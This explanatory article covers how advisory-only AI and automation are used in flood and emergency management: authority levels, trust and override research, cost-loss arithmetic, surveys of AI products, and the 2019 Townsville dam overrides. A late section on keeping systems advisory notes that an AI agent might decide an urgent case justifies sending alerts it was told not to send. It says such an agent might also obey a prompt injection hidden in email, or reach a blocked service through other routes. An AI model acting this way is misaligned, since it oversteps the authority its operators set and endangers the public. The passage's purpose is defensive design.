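# Advisory-only AI in emergency management: who decides, and what happens when people overrule the system

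## What it means for a system to advise and not act

An advisory-only system can recommend an action but has no means or permission to carry it out. Such systems are used in floods, wildfires and emergency calls, and a person decides what to do with the advice. At a dam, for example, a forecasting program might use rainfall and river levels to recommend opening gate 3 by half a metre before midnight. If the crew on duty is concerned about houses downstream and leaves the gate shut, it stays shut because the program cannot operate the motor.

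The program might be a trained AI model, a set of fixed rules, or an ordinary forecast with a threshold attached. Each can give bad advice in different ways, but the type of program doesn't change who decides. Knowing the outcome will make it seem easier than it is to judge whether a crew decided well.

### Four grades of authority

Decision authority is the power of a person, an office or a machine to make an action happen or stop it. Attempts to grade it go back to 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the scales that developers now apply to AI agents back to that one. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the 1978 scale in 2000, and Shneiderman (2020) reprints their ten levels in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At level 1 the computer offers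 no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the human, and tells the human less as the level rises.

The 2000 paper also divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system that only informs can do all of the first two stages but none of the last two. Four grades are enough for emergency management.

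| Grade | What the system does | If nobody responds | Place in the 2000 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows measurements or a forecast | Nothing happens | First two stages only |
| Recommends | Proposes one or more actions | Nothing happens | Levels 2 to 5 |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces an action, waits, then carries it out | The action goes ahead | Level 6 |
| Acts alone | Carries out the action and may report it | The action goes ahead | Levels 7 to 10 |

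The third column matters most, but the names of the grades can obscure it. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) collects several scales for uncrewed ships. In a British industry code, "delegated" control means that the vessel declares what it intends to do and goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. Bureau Veritas, which certifies ships, uses "delegated" for a system whose decisions a human must confirm. If the operator doesn't respond, the action goes ahead under the British code but not under Bureau Veritas's definition.

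The American Bureau of Shipping also reduces the ten levels to four, but it groups level 6 with level 7. That grouping is too coarse for a floodgate, because a crew that learns of a release after it has begun cannot recover the water already released.

Level 5 is an awkward case because the system has the means to act and lacks only permission. A person who approves everything without looking has, in practice, given the authority away. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, lists "meaningless approvals" among the open design problems for agents that ask before consequential steps. The paper's scale defines five roles for the user, from operator to observer, but it has no place for a system that cannot act, because even at the lowest level the agent acts on command.

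Shneiderman objects to placing human control and machine control at opposite ends of a single line, because it suggests that more automation must mean less human control. He wants designers to aim for high levels of both. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. The objection is fair, and the four grades avoid the problem only because they measure authority alone. A float switch that opens a valve is therefore in the fourth grade, though it has no intelligence, while a program that simulates a thousand storms and then prints a suggestion is in the second.

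Shneiderman gives airbags and pacemakers as examples of machines that have good reason to act alone, because a human has no time to step in. He also warns against excessive human control, and cites train systems that stop a driver from taking a curve too fast. The automatic dam gates at Townsville in Australia and the computer-controlled storm surge barrier at Rotterdam belong in the last two rows of the table. A person who wants to override a system that acts unless vetoed has to object before the time runs out, and a person who wants to override one that acts alone has to take manual control. If the system only recommends, the person just has to decide against the recommendation.

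### How people respond to advice

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the relation between reliance and compliance*, distinguish two responses to an alarm system. Compliance is acting when the system signals a need to act, as when an evacuation officer sends the buses because the screen shows a flood warning. Reliance is holding back when the system gives no alarm, as when the same officer goes home at six because the screen shows no warning. Under Meyer's earlier theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed events should reduce reliance.

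Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials where nothing was wrong. The fourth group's alarm missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm.

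After a true alarm, students with the perfect system responded in 0.41 seconds on average. Those with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds, presumably because they checked first. Students with the miss-prone system responded in 0.37 seconds, so misses did not reduce compliance. False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. Even while the alarm was silent, students with the false-alarm-prone system kept glancing at the gauge and steered worse, and they detected failures less well than students with no alarm at all.

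However, the gauge failed in half of all trials, whereas a flood crew may wait years for one true alarm. The students also knew in advance which kind of error to expect. Wiczorek and colleagues found compliance relatively stable in a visual scanning task, so it is not settled how easily one habit undermines the other.

Automation bias means accepting a system's output, or its lack of a warning, without enough checking. It produces two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when, for example, a river gauge jams, the screen shows no warning, and the duty officer does nothing although callers are reporting water in the street. A commission error occurs when, for example, a dispatcher sends an ambulance to the address on the screen although the caller has just given a different one. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people's performance on the same events with and without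 an automated aid. The aid itself caused the omission errors, which rules out general carelessness as the explanation. It also modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a system's advice more readily than equally good human advice, often after seeing the system err. For example, a fire commander might ignore a camera system after it mistakes dust for smoke, but forgive a human lookout for the same mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched an algorithm perform were especially averse to it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same error.

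*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. A dam crew might then accept advice to open the gate half a metre if it could change the opening to forty centimetres. Being able to make that change makes the crew more willing to use the system, but it does not show that forty centimetres is the better opening.

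### When acting is worth its cost

To call a crew too trusting or too suspicious, one needs a standard for when the action was worth taking. Weather forecasters have long used the cost-loss rule, and Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, derive it for floods. Let $C$ be the cost of acting, $L_a$ the loss that acting would avoid, $L_u$ the loss that a flood causes in any case, and $P$ the forecast probability of a flood. Acting costs $C$ for certain, plus $L_u$ if the flood comes. Waiting costs both losses if the flood comes. Acting has the lower expected cost when

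$$C + P L_u < P (L_a + L_u), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad P > \frac{C}{L_a}.$$

The unavoidable loss appears on both sides and drops out.

If closing a flood barrier costs 1 million, mostly in delayed shipping, and prevents 50 million in flood damage, closing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 2%, the ratio of the two. Suppose the forecast probability is 3% on each of a hundred nights. Closing every time costs 100 million, while leaving the barrier open leads to three floods on average, or 150 million in damage. Closing is therefore the better policy, even though about ninety-seven of the hundred closures will turn out to have been unnecessary.

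Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same calculation to the fable. Responding to a shout costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total, while the three sheep at risk are worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore shout whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, and as many as nine in ten shouts may be false.

A person or system is too cautious when its action threshold, the probability at which it acts, is below the cost-loss ratio. This definition does not depend on counting false alarms. An operator who closes the barrier whenever the chance of damage is 1% spends 100 million over a hundred such nights to prevent 50 million in damage. An operator who waits for 10% is not cautious enough, but may well have a better reputation because they order fewer unnecessary closures.

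The everyday sense of "act" is misleading here, because an advisory-only rule treats opening a dam gate and leaving it shut the same way. Leaving the gate shut feels cautious because people tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting. They blame the crew if it opens the gate and the low road floods, but they blame the rain if the gate stays shut and the lake overtops the dam.

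In practice, the values in the fraction are hard to estimate. $L_a$ is the loss that the response will actually avoid, and warnings reach some people late and others not at all. Verkade and Werner multiply the British government's targets for timely forecasts and effective responses, and find that the avoided loss would be half of the theoretical maximum. If acting saved only 25 of the 50 million, the threshold would double to 4%.

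People also stop heeding warnings when there are too many false alarms. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that compliance falls as the warning threshold falls. In their simplest version, with a very low cost-loss ratio, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service then used for its early warnings. The figure depends heavily on their assumptions, including that every forecast probability is equally common. When they instead assume that high probabilities are rare, as they are for extreme events, and that the public is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%. They acknowledge that the link between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood.

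The case for issuing a warning also changes as forecasters wait. *When to issue a flood warning* (2014) treats the warning as a real-time decision, made while the forecast, the people at risk and the forecaster's reputation all change. In Verkade and Werner's case study, warning earlier did not always reduce the risk further, because earlier forecasts are less certain.

A recommendation to open the gate combines an estimate of probability with a judgement about costs, and a crew can dispute either. It might doubt the probability because it knows a gauge has jammed, or the costs because the program's damage table omits a school camp on the river bank. The on-screen recommendation shows neither figure. A system that uses a single-value forecast may not state a probability. It recommends action when the predicted level passes a set mark, and whoever chose that mark implicitly chose the probability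 threshold for acting.

### What overriding costs and saves

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 10 of them are wrong. The crew overrules 8 of the wrong ones and 12 of the right ones. Suppose also that accepting a wrong recommendation does 2 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 1.

| | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
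| The crew overrules 20 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

The crew's 20 overrides raised the number of errors from 10 to 14 but lowered the total cost from 20 to 16. The crew was therefore worth having, even though 12 of its overrides were mistaken. An auditor who counted only errors would have told the crew to stop overriding the system.

Overriding reduces the total loss here as long as accepting a wrong recommendation causes more than one and a half times the loss of rejecting a right one (12 divided by 8). If the values are reversed, so that rejecting a right recommendation causes a loss of 2 and accepting a wrong one causes a loss of 1, the crew's overrides raise the total from 10 to 26.

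Whether overruling helps also depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose the manufacturer halves the errors to 5 in 100, and the crew still overrules 80% of the wrong recommendations and about 13% of the right ones. At the original costs, accepting every recommendation now costs 10, while the crew's approach costs nearly 15. The crew is no worse at its job, but it has fewer errors to catch and still rejects good advice at the same rate.

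People can be much better than this at choosing which alarms to override. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students with the false-alarm-prone system followed only 35% of the false alarms and 93% of the true ones. At those average rates, 72 alarms, 32 of them false, would lead to about 14 errors, compared with 32 if the students obeyed every alarm. But the students could read the gauge themselves, and a crew with no independent source to check would probably not do as well.

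The arithmetic rests on the assumptions that every error of a kind causes the same loss, that correct decisions cause none, that deciding takes the crew no time, and that somebody can sort the recommendations into right and wrong. The last assumption is the weakest. If "wrong" means that no flood followed, a system that correctly recommends closing the barrier at a 3% chance of flooding will be counted wrong 97 times in 100, and a crew that learned from that score would soon overrule it every time.

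### A good decision and a good outcome

In the dam example, the crew left the gate shut, the lake peaked just below the crest, and everybody will remember a good call. Suppose the program had put the chance of overtopping at 10%. The lake would then stay below the crest nine times in ten, so a good outcome was likely whether or not the crew had judged well. The lake's peak level doesn't show whether they did, because that also depends on how much harm opening the gate would have done. If it would have done so little that opening the gate was worthwhile even at a 2% chance of overtopping, the crew made a bad decision and had a good outcome. If opening it would certainly have flooded the low road, acting would have done much more harm, and the same decision may have been sound.

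A single quiet night is weak evidence that the crew judged the danger better than the program did. Suppose the program put the chance of overtopping at 10% and the crew privately put it at 1%. A quiet night then had a 90% chance by the program's estimate and a 99% chance by the crew's, so it favours the crew's estimate by a factor of 1.1. It would take about two dozen quiet nights in a row to favour the crew's estimate by ten to one, while a single overtopping would favour the program's by the same amount. Neither would be proof, but crews mostly experience quiet nights, which are the weaker evidence.

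A counterfactual is an estimate of what would have happened if the crew had chosen differently. Engineers can rerun a model of the river with the gate open to estimate how far the lake would have dropped and how many houses on the low road would have flooded, then compare the results with what actually happened. These estimates are less reliable for people's behavior than for water levels, because someone has to guess whether the residents would have left in time.

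Engineers can run the model with the rain that actually fell to see how the override changed the outcome. To judge the decision, they have to run the model over the whole range of rainfall that the forecast allowed at the time, weighted by probability. An override can improve the outcome and still have been a bad decision given the forecast.

With enough events, a record can stand in for some of this. Verkade and Werner score a warning system on a scale between two imaginary ones, one that never warns and one that is never wrong. Consider an invented record of ten floods, with the barrier's figures of 1 million for a closure and 50 million for a flood. The total cost would be 500 million without warnings and 10 million with perfect ones. If the system recommends 100 closures, catching nine floods and missing one, following it costs 150 million. If a crew overrules 71 of the 91 false alarms,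 that looks like excellent judgement, but if it also overrules two of the nine correct warnings, the cost rises to 177 million.

If a closure cost 5 million, the ranking would reverse. Following the system would cost 550 million, more than having no warnings at all, and the crew's overrides would reduce that to 285 million. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but the system's threshold was set for cheap closures. Until someone changes it, the crew is adjusting for the higher closure cost by hand.

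## AI flood forecasts and planning tools in use

Google has used AI models to forecast river floods since 2018. It publishes the forecasts for free on Flood Hub, a public map. Flood Hub does not control dam gates or sirens, and officials can ignore a forecast they doubt.

### From rainfall to a warning

Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google, describe the river model in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*. The model makes a separate forecast for each catchment, the area of land that drains to a given point on a river. Its inputs are a year of past weather, a weather forecast for the coming week, and fixed facts about the catchment such as its size, slope and soil.

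The model is a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes a sequence one day at a time and carries a set of numbers forward as memory. It needs this memory because the effect of rain depends on how wet the ground already is. Fifty millimetres on saturated ground may flood a valley that would have absorbed it after a dry month. Engineers usually account for this by tuning a physical model to each river, but that requires long records of measured flow, and many rivers have no gauge. Nearing and colleagues trained a single model for all rivers on records from 5,680 gauges, and it can make forecasts for catchments that have no gauge.

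For each of the next seven days, the model gives a range of possible flows and their probabilities. A flow in cubic metres per second means little to a mayor, so it is then compared with a threshold. On a river with a gauge, the water agency may already have set a danger level. Elsewhere, the threshold can be based on a return period. A five-year flow, for example, is one the river has about a 20% chance of reaching in any given year.

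Another model can then estimate which fields and streets the water would cover. Nevo, Morin and colleagues (2022), in *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework*, describe the system Google built for large rivers in India and Bangladesh. The system checks gauge data, forecasts river levels, maps the flooding and distributes alerts.

A return period describes only the river. A five-year flow might cover an empty meadow in one place and reach a hospital basement in another, so the same threshold can be too cautious for the meadow and not cautious enough for the hospital. The cost-loss rule requires local information about what a flood would damage and what a response would save, which a global river model doesn't have.

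In most countries a national weather or water agency issues the official flood warning, and a mayor, governor or district officer orders any evacuation. Google's forecast is advice to the agency's forecasters, who can compare it with their own models and gauges before they decide whether to issue a warning.

A forecast is less clearly just advice when it reaches residents directly. Nevo and colleagues report that more than 100 million alerts went to residents, authorities and emergency organisations during the 2021 monsoon. A family may leave home because of a phone alert even if the district officer has not ordered an evacuation. Google has no authority over the evacuation order, but whoever controls the phone alerts decides whether to send them.

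### How good the forecasts are

Nearing and colleagues tested Google's model on catchments and years left out of its training. They compared it with the Global Flood Awareness System, a public forecasting service run by the European Union's Copernicus programme. Google's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as the European system's same-day estimates, or better. The model's accuracy for five-year flows was similar to or better than the European system's for one-year flows, which are smaller and more common.

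Reliability here combines two measures. Precision is the share of forecast floods that happen, and recall is the share of actual floods that the model forecast. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A single score is useful for comparing models but isn't enough for an emergency office to choose one. Suppose a river floods 20 times. Forecast A catches 12 of the floods and gives 12 false alarms, so its precision is 0.5, its recall 0.6 and its F1 score about 0.55. Forecast B catches 18 floods but gives 30 false alarms, for a slightly worse F1 score of about 0.53. If a missed flood does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, however, A's errors do 92 units of harm and B's do 50.

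The test was also lenient about timing, since it counted a forecast as correct if the predicted and observed flows crossed their thresholds within two days of each other. That is precise enough for moving relief supplies into a region, but not for choosing which night to evacuate a nursing home. The results apply to rivers that rise over days and don't show how well the model would predict a flash flood in a small valley. Google's own researchers ran the comparison, so an agency that plans to rely on the forecasts has good reason to repeat it on its own rivers, with its own thresholds.

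### What the market offers

Flood forecasting is a small part of the market for AI in emergency management. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the AI products that American emergency managers could buy. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, carried out the study, and the Markle Foundation funded it as part of an initiative to advance the responsible use of AI in disasters.

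The researchers narrowed 1,892 candidates to 1,179 products from 717 companies, all headquartered in the United States. AI agents collected the product details from public sources, and a model from a different developer checked them. Seven analysts reviewed a random sample of 240 products and confirmed at least 90% of the entries for each feature. The survey is a fairly careful account of what companies offer, but the researchers did not test how well the products work.

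About 53% of the products support the response to a disaster, 36% support recovery and 12% support preparedness. Each of the 45 tasks in the survey has at least nine products, but more than three quarters of the response products help monitor hazards or coordinate an incident, while few help clear debris or manage fatalities. Only about a quarter of the products were designed for emergency management. Nearly half are general tools, such as translation services and meeting assistants, that might be useful in a disaster.

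Jensen and colleagues did not record whether each product recommends or acts. They found that in public alerts, protective decisions and evacuations, AI is used mostly early on, to detect a hazard, model its path or draft a message. Delivering the alert, issuing the order and moving residents then depend on fixed rules or people. The survey's descriptions suggest the following division of work for five kinds of product.

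| Kind of product | What the AI or software does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Flood forecast-to-action | Turns forecasts of depth and timing into recommendations | An official decides |
| Evacuation traffic modelling | Predicts congestion and clearance times | An official chooses zones and routes |
| Mass notification | Assesses threats and drafts messages | Rule-based software delivers the alert |
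| Facility alerting | Detects a gun or an environmental hazard | Connected devices in the building can sound the alarm |
| Microgrid control | Balances generators, batteries and solar panels | The controller operates the equipment |

The survey lists Flood Hub under the first kind, but the fit is loose, because a map showing a river passing its danger level informs an official without recommending a step such as closing a road.

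The last row shows that some products in this market already have authority to act, mainly where equipment has to respond faster than a person could. More often, the AI supplies information to a process that someone else completes. Even then, a person may have very little to decide. If an office sets its notification software to send a message whenever a forecast passes a threshold, no human approves the individual alert, even though the AI only supplied a number.

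### What practitioners say they would accept

The same initiative asked emergency managers what they wanted. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations, held between December 2025 and March 2026. Officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns took part in the first workshops. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute and a partner in the Markle initiative, was the organiser. Participants had agreed to spend time discussing AI, so they may be more open to it than their colleagues.

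Participants proposed 40 uses for AI. The most popular was predictive analytics to support decisions, such as projecting where a disaster will do damage so that an office can send resources there first. Participants also wanted help picking out the important facts from large numbers of messages. One rural manager described "constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise". Several hoped that AI could connect written plans with current conditions and identify when a plan calls for action. For instance, a county flood plan might require crews to close the river road when the gauge passes four metres, and a program could point this out as soon as the forecast reached that level.

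They would accept some automation, but not full automation. Under the report's principles, public officials remain accountable for decisions based on AI output. The report also recommends, among other safeguards, that a person validate the output before anyone acts on it. One city is building dispatch software that automates notifications after a human approves them. Another jurisdiction uses a language model to assess its plans against set criteria, and an experienced planner checks the result.

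There was also some interest in more autonomous systems, and the 40 uses include automating internal notifications and "elements" of the public alert process. Mistakenly notifying the on-call engineer to check a screen does little harm, but a mistaken evacuation alert to 50,000 people could block the roads. An office could reasonably let software send the engineer's notification automatically and require a person to sign off on the evacuation alert.

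Participants worried about inaccurate models, lost oversight and weaker human judgement. Some feared that inexperienced staff would miss errors in a language model's output and base recommendations on them. This is automation bias, and requiring human approval for everything doesn't solve it, because the approver may be the person least able to spot the mistake. Yet when experts listed their criteria for choosing a product, they mentioned performance and cost most often, and the risk of error or misuse ranked only eleventh of 14.

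Staff are already using language models without waiting for a policy. Some use an approved model, while others use personal accounts and enter only public information. The Markle Foundation's own report, *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), which summarises both studies, treats this informal use as a sign of risk and of unmet demand. It announces pilots with a small group of agencies and proposes research into when human review is essential. For now, the support for human approval is based on what practitioners say they want, and there is little evidence of how well they review AI advice during a real flood.

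### How to keep a system advisory

A county flood office might have a forecasting program, river gauges and a service that can send an alert to every phone in the county. If the office wants the program's advice but doesn't want it to send alerts or move gates, it can design the system so that the program is unable to do either.

The first step in keeping the system advisory is to give the forecasting computer no network connection to the gate controllers and no password for the alert service. If it recommends opening gate 3, an operator has to walk to the control panel or log in to a separate system to open it.

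The program needs data, but the office can make its access read-only, so that it can read the river level without being able to change the gauge record, the danger threshold or the contact list. This restriction matters even when the program has no access to the gates. If an automatic gate opens at a recorded level of four metres, a program that can rewrite the gauge record can open the gate indirectly.

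The alert service accepts a message only after a specific person on duty has signed in and approved it. The approval should apply only to the exact text, area and time that person approved. Otherwise, if an official approves a warning for one street at six o'clock, the software could use the same approval to warn the whole town at nine.

This is harder in a small office. Greenberg and Anderson cite a national study that found more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee. If that person is asleep, the alert is delayed. A system that sends the alert after ten minutes without a reply is no longer advisory, because it acts unless someone vetoes it. A deputy or an agreement with a neighbouring county solves the problem without giving the software authority to send alerts.

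The office keeps a log that neither the program nor the duty officer can edit. It records the forecast, the threshold, the recommendation, when someone opened it, and what they decided and why. An investigator can use the log to tell an override from a message that nobody read, though the log can't prevent either. It should include decisions to do nothing, since those leave no other trace.

These measures have to cover the whole chain of products. Jensen and colleagues found that most AI products handle only a narrow part of a task, so an office may have to combine several, and that 62% of products need technical work to connect them to existing systems. Each connection could give a product more access than it needs. For example, a forecasting product may be unable to send alerts, but if a technician connects it to notification software that sends them automatically, the combined system will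 issue alerts without a person deciding to, even though the forecasting company could still truthfully describe its product as advisory.

Telling a capable AI agent not to act is a much weaker safeguard than denying it the means to act. An AI agent is a system that can plan several steps and use other software to carry them out. Suppose an emergency management office gives an agent access to its email, gauge database and alert service, and instructs it to draft warnings but never send them. The agent can still send a warning, and the instruction only makes this less likely. It might misread the instruction, decide that an urgent case is an exception, or follow a command hidden in an incoming email, an attack known as prompt injection. In 2026, AI agents acted beyond what their operators had authorised.

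Removing an agent's password for the alert service is better than telling it not to use the service, but the office still has to look for other ways the agent could send a warning. An agent that can send ordinary email could write to the local radio station, and one that can run code might find a password that someone left in a file. The more an agent can do for the office, the more work it takes to keep it advisory, and a program that only calculates river levels is far easier to contain.

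None of these controls improves the advice or guarantees that it arrives. About 78% of the products in the RAND survey need a continuous internet connection, which floods often cut. An officer may take a screen with no warnings to mean that the river is safe, so the display should show when the last forecast arrived and raise an alarm if the next one is late.

### Why flood models go unused

Officials can also ignore good advice, as they did long before the current AI products existed. Leskens, Brugnach and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in the Netherlands in *Why are decisions in flood disaster management so poorly supported by information from flood models?* The models were physical simulations of water flowing over land, not trained AI, so their errors may differ from those of a trained model. The findings still apply to how an office passes a forecast from the specialists who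 produce it to the people who decide.

The researchers reviewed ten evaluation reports from 2003 to 2012, four on real floods or threatened floods and six on exercises. They also interviewed 15 professionals at one regional water board and organised an exercise for about 100 people around Delft. In the exercise, heavy rain threatened the inner city and the automatic sluices failed, so crews had to close them by hand. Then a truck carrying poison crashed into one of the main pumps. Participants had to choose between opening the sluices, which would dilute the poison but flood the city, and keeping them closed, which would leave the poison in the inner city.

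A detailed flood map may not be enough in a dilemma like this. The model could simulate the spread of polluted water at a resolution of one metre, but the specialists running it could not produce a useful answer until someone in the field told them which sluices had closed and whether the pump still worked.

The evaluation reports showed that officials largely neglected the flood models and used elevation maps and rules of thumb instead. Because these were less detailed, officials assumed the worst case. An evacuation plan might cover all the land below the highest expected water level, including areas the water would never reach. Leskens and colleagues note that this sometimes led to unnecessary evacuations.

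They found several reasons for it. The models were too slow to run during an emergency. Specialists often didn't know the actual situation in the field, and the scenarios they had calculated in advance had to be interpreted before anyone could use them. Decision-makers also doubted whether the results were reliable enough to act on.

The 2026 evidence supports some parts of this explanation better than others. Speed is much less of an obstacle for river forecasts, because a trained network can produce one quickly and Flood Hub publishes forecasts before anyone asks. But a forecast of the river's natural flow doesn't show a crew what will happen if a sluice jams, unless someone has built a model that includes the sluice and entered the sluice's current state.

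Getting field information into the model remains difficult. Participants in the Aspen workshops described systems that cannot exchange data and staff who copy information by hand. Jensen and colleagues found that most monitoring products supply only one type of information, such as weather or satellite images, and leave the office to combine it with everything else. Risk products tend to give a score without turning it into a decision. A county that buys an excellent river forecast might still have nobody who can work out which roads to close.

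Doubts about reliability also persist. The Aspen experts mentioned performance more often than any other criterion, and they wanted to know whether a product had worked in real events or only in simulations. Such caution is sensible, and not every unused forecast is a sign of algorithm aversion. An official who has never seen how a model performed on the local river has no good reason to trust it over a familiar gauge.

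The American studies add another reason, a shortage of staff, money and technical skill. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which only 11% of local emergency offices, and the same share of state offices, had an in-house AI resource. But a lack of resources can't be the whole explanation, because Dutch water boards had access to some of the most advanced flood models in the world and specialists to run them, and their officials still used the elevation map.

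## Townsville 2019, when people overruled automatic dam gates

Ross River Dam, upstream of the Australian city of Townsville, has automatic spillway gates. When the lake reaches a set level, hydraulic rams raise the gates without anyone's approval. The system is rule-based automation rather than AI, and it operates the gates directly instead of giving advice. During a record flood in February 2019, the city council took the gates out of automatic control four times.

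Some of the case still applies to AI, including who may override a system, how long permission takes, and how to tell afterwards whether the override helped. But a fixed rule is much more predictable than a trained model. Anyone who had read the dam's emergency plan knew what the gates would do at each lake level.

### How the gates work

The dam's main purpose is to store drinking water, and its secondary purpose is to reduce floods. Townsville City Council owns it, and SunWater, a company owned by the state of Queensland, operates it. *Independent Review of Ross River Flooding, February 2019* (Caddis, 2019) describes the gates and reconstructs the flood. Caddis works for the engineering consultancy BMT, and the state's emergency management inspector commissioned the review.

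The lake is full at 38.55 metres above sea level. At 38.65 metres the middle of the three gates starts to open, and the outer two soon follow. They open further in steps as the lake rises, and the last two steps are by far the largest. At 42.75 metres the middle gate opens fully, which raises the release from about 1,000 cubic metres a second to about 1,300. At 43 metres the outer gates also open fully, and the release reaches about 1,875. The river below the dam can carry only about 500 cubic metres a second before it floods properties.

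The council had chosen these levels after studying the gates in 2012 and 2013. It decided to hold water back until the lake was higher. According to the Inspector-General Emergency Management's *2019 Monsoon Trough Rainfall and Flood Review* (2019), the change would spare up to 90% of the properties that a 100-year flood would otherwise affect. But water held back during a moderate flood takes up room that the lake may need if the rain continues.

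The rule uses only the current lake level, not forecast rain. With the lake at 40 metres, the gates open by the same amount on a dry evening as on the eve of a week-long storm. People who have seen the forecast therefore have reasonable grounds to override the gates. SunWater's operators can switch to manual control, but only if the council directs them to.

### A request, an order and a reply

Heavy rain began on 27 January 2019, when the lake was about 65% full. It was full three days later, and the gates began to open automatically that afternoon. By 31 January the lake was well over a metre above its full level, and the Bureau of Meteorology forecast another 273 millimetres of rain in 48 hours.

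At 1:19 that afternoon, the Townsville Local Disaster Management Group asked the council and SunWater to open the gates manually, earlier than the emergency plan called for. The mayor chairs the group, which includes the council, the police and other emergency services. Purtill, Bendall and Moorhead (2019) describe much of what followed in *Manual operation of the RRD #2*, a chain of emails between the state regulator, SunWater and the council, with SunWater's preliminary log of the gate decisions attached.

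SunWater, then a defendant in the litigation over the 2011 Brisbane flood, would not act on the group's request alone and asked for an instruction from the dam's owner. Scott Moorhead, who made the council's decisions about the dam, sent a formal order at 2:35 pm and withdrew it 39 minutes later. According to the log, the reason was a breakdown in the council's approvals process, and a gate was about to move automatically anyway.

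The council had meanwhile asked the regulator whether it could depart from the plan. James Purtill, head of the state department responsible for dam safety, replied early that evening that the decision belonged to the council as the dam's owner. The law required the council to prepare an emergency plan but did not expressly require it to always follow the plan, because an owner might face a situation the plan did not cover. Purtill did not say whether opening the gates early was a good idea.

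The gates stayed in automatic control overnight. Townsville City Council's *Submission to the Office of the Inspector-General Emergency Management* (2019) states that the delay did no material harm, because the rising lake had opened the gates as far as the group wanted.

### Four periods of manual control

Moorhead explained the council's reasoning in an email the next morning. SunWater had modelled the lake using two rainfall forecasts. The first, a total with about a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, gave a peak release of 716 cubic metres a second on 3 February. The second, a total with about a one-in-ten chance, gave a peak of more than 1,877. The council ordered all three gates open to 2.75 metres, for a release of about 706 cubic metres a second.

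The council had chosen that figure to keep the release just under the peak in the first forecast. If that forecast came true, people downstream would get roughly the flow they would have got anyway, but sooner. If the second came true, the lake would have a little more room. The policy would have done the most harm if much less rain had fallen than either forecast assumed, because a release of 706 is enough on its own to flood properties. Moorhead allowed for this by asking SunWater to tell the council if less water arrived than predicted, so that they could agree on closing the gates.

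Two more checks delayed the order. SunWater asked the council to specify the contract clauses it was acting under. Then the state's disaster management committee asked for the release to wait until the mayor and the council's chief executive confirmed that people downstream had been told. Manual control began shortly before noon, more than 22 hours after the group's first request.

| Manual control | Length | What the council ordered | Its reason |
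|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February, 11:40 am to 5:07 pm | About 5.5 hours | All gates open to 2.75 m | Make room for forecast rain |
| 1 February, 8:20 pm to 3 February, 12:24 pm | About 40 hours | All gates to 3.25 m, then 3.75 m | The forecasts had worsened |
| 4 February, 11:52 am to 9:00 pm | About 9 hours | All gates held fully open | More heavy rain was possible |
| 5 February, 12:25 pm to 7 February, 10:52 am | About 46.5 hours | Gates held at 3.25 m, then lowered | Stop them opening fully again |

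The first period ended because the lake reached 41.5 metres, the level at which the council had told SunWater to return the gates to automatic control. SunWater had asked for an exact level. Without one, the gates could have stayed at 2.75 metres even after the lake rose high enough that the automatic rule would have opened them further.

That evening the expected peak rose to 1,208 cubic metres a second, and the council ordered the gates opened to 3.25 metres. By the afternoon of 2 February the lake was still rising, the expected peak was 1,305, and the council ordered them opened to 3.75 metres. Both times it told SunWater that the earlier openings had caused minimal effects downstream, so the operators did not need to wait an hour between steps.

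The overrides also made later ones harder to plan. *Urgent update on Ross River Dam Situation* (Purtill and Bendall, 2019) passed on SunWater's forecast for 2 February, which came with a warning that predicted lake levels and releases would be unreliable while the gates were in manual control. Predicting the lake level requires predicting the gate settings, which is easy when the gates follow a fixed rule and much harder when a committee meets twice a day to decide. The same problem could arise with an AI system if its forecasts are based on people following its recommendations. After an override, someone has to enter the actual gate settings into the model, or its next recommendation will be based on the wrong ones.

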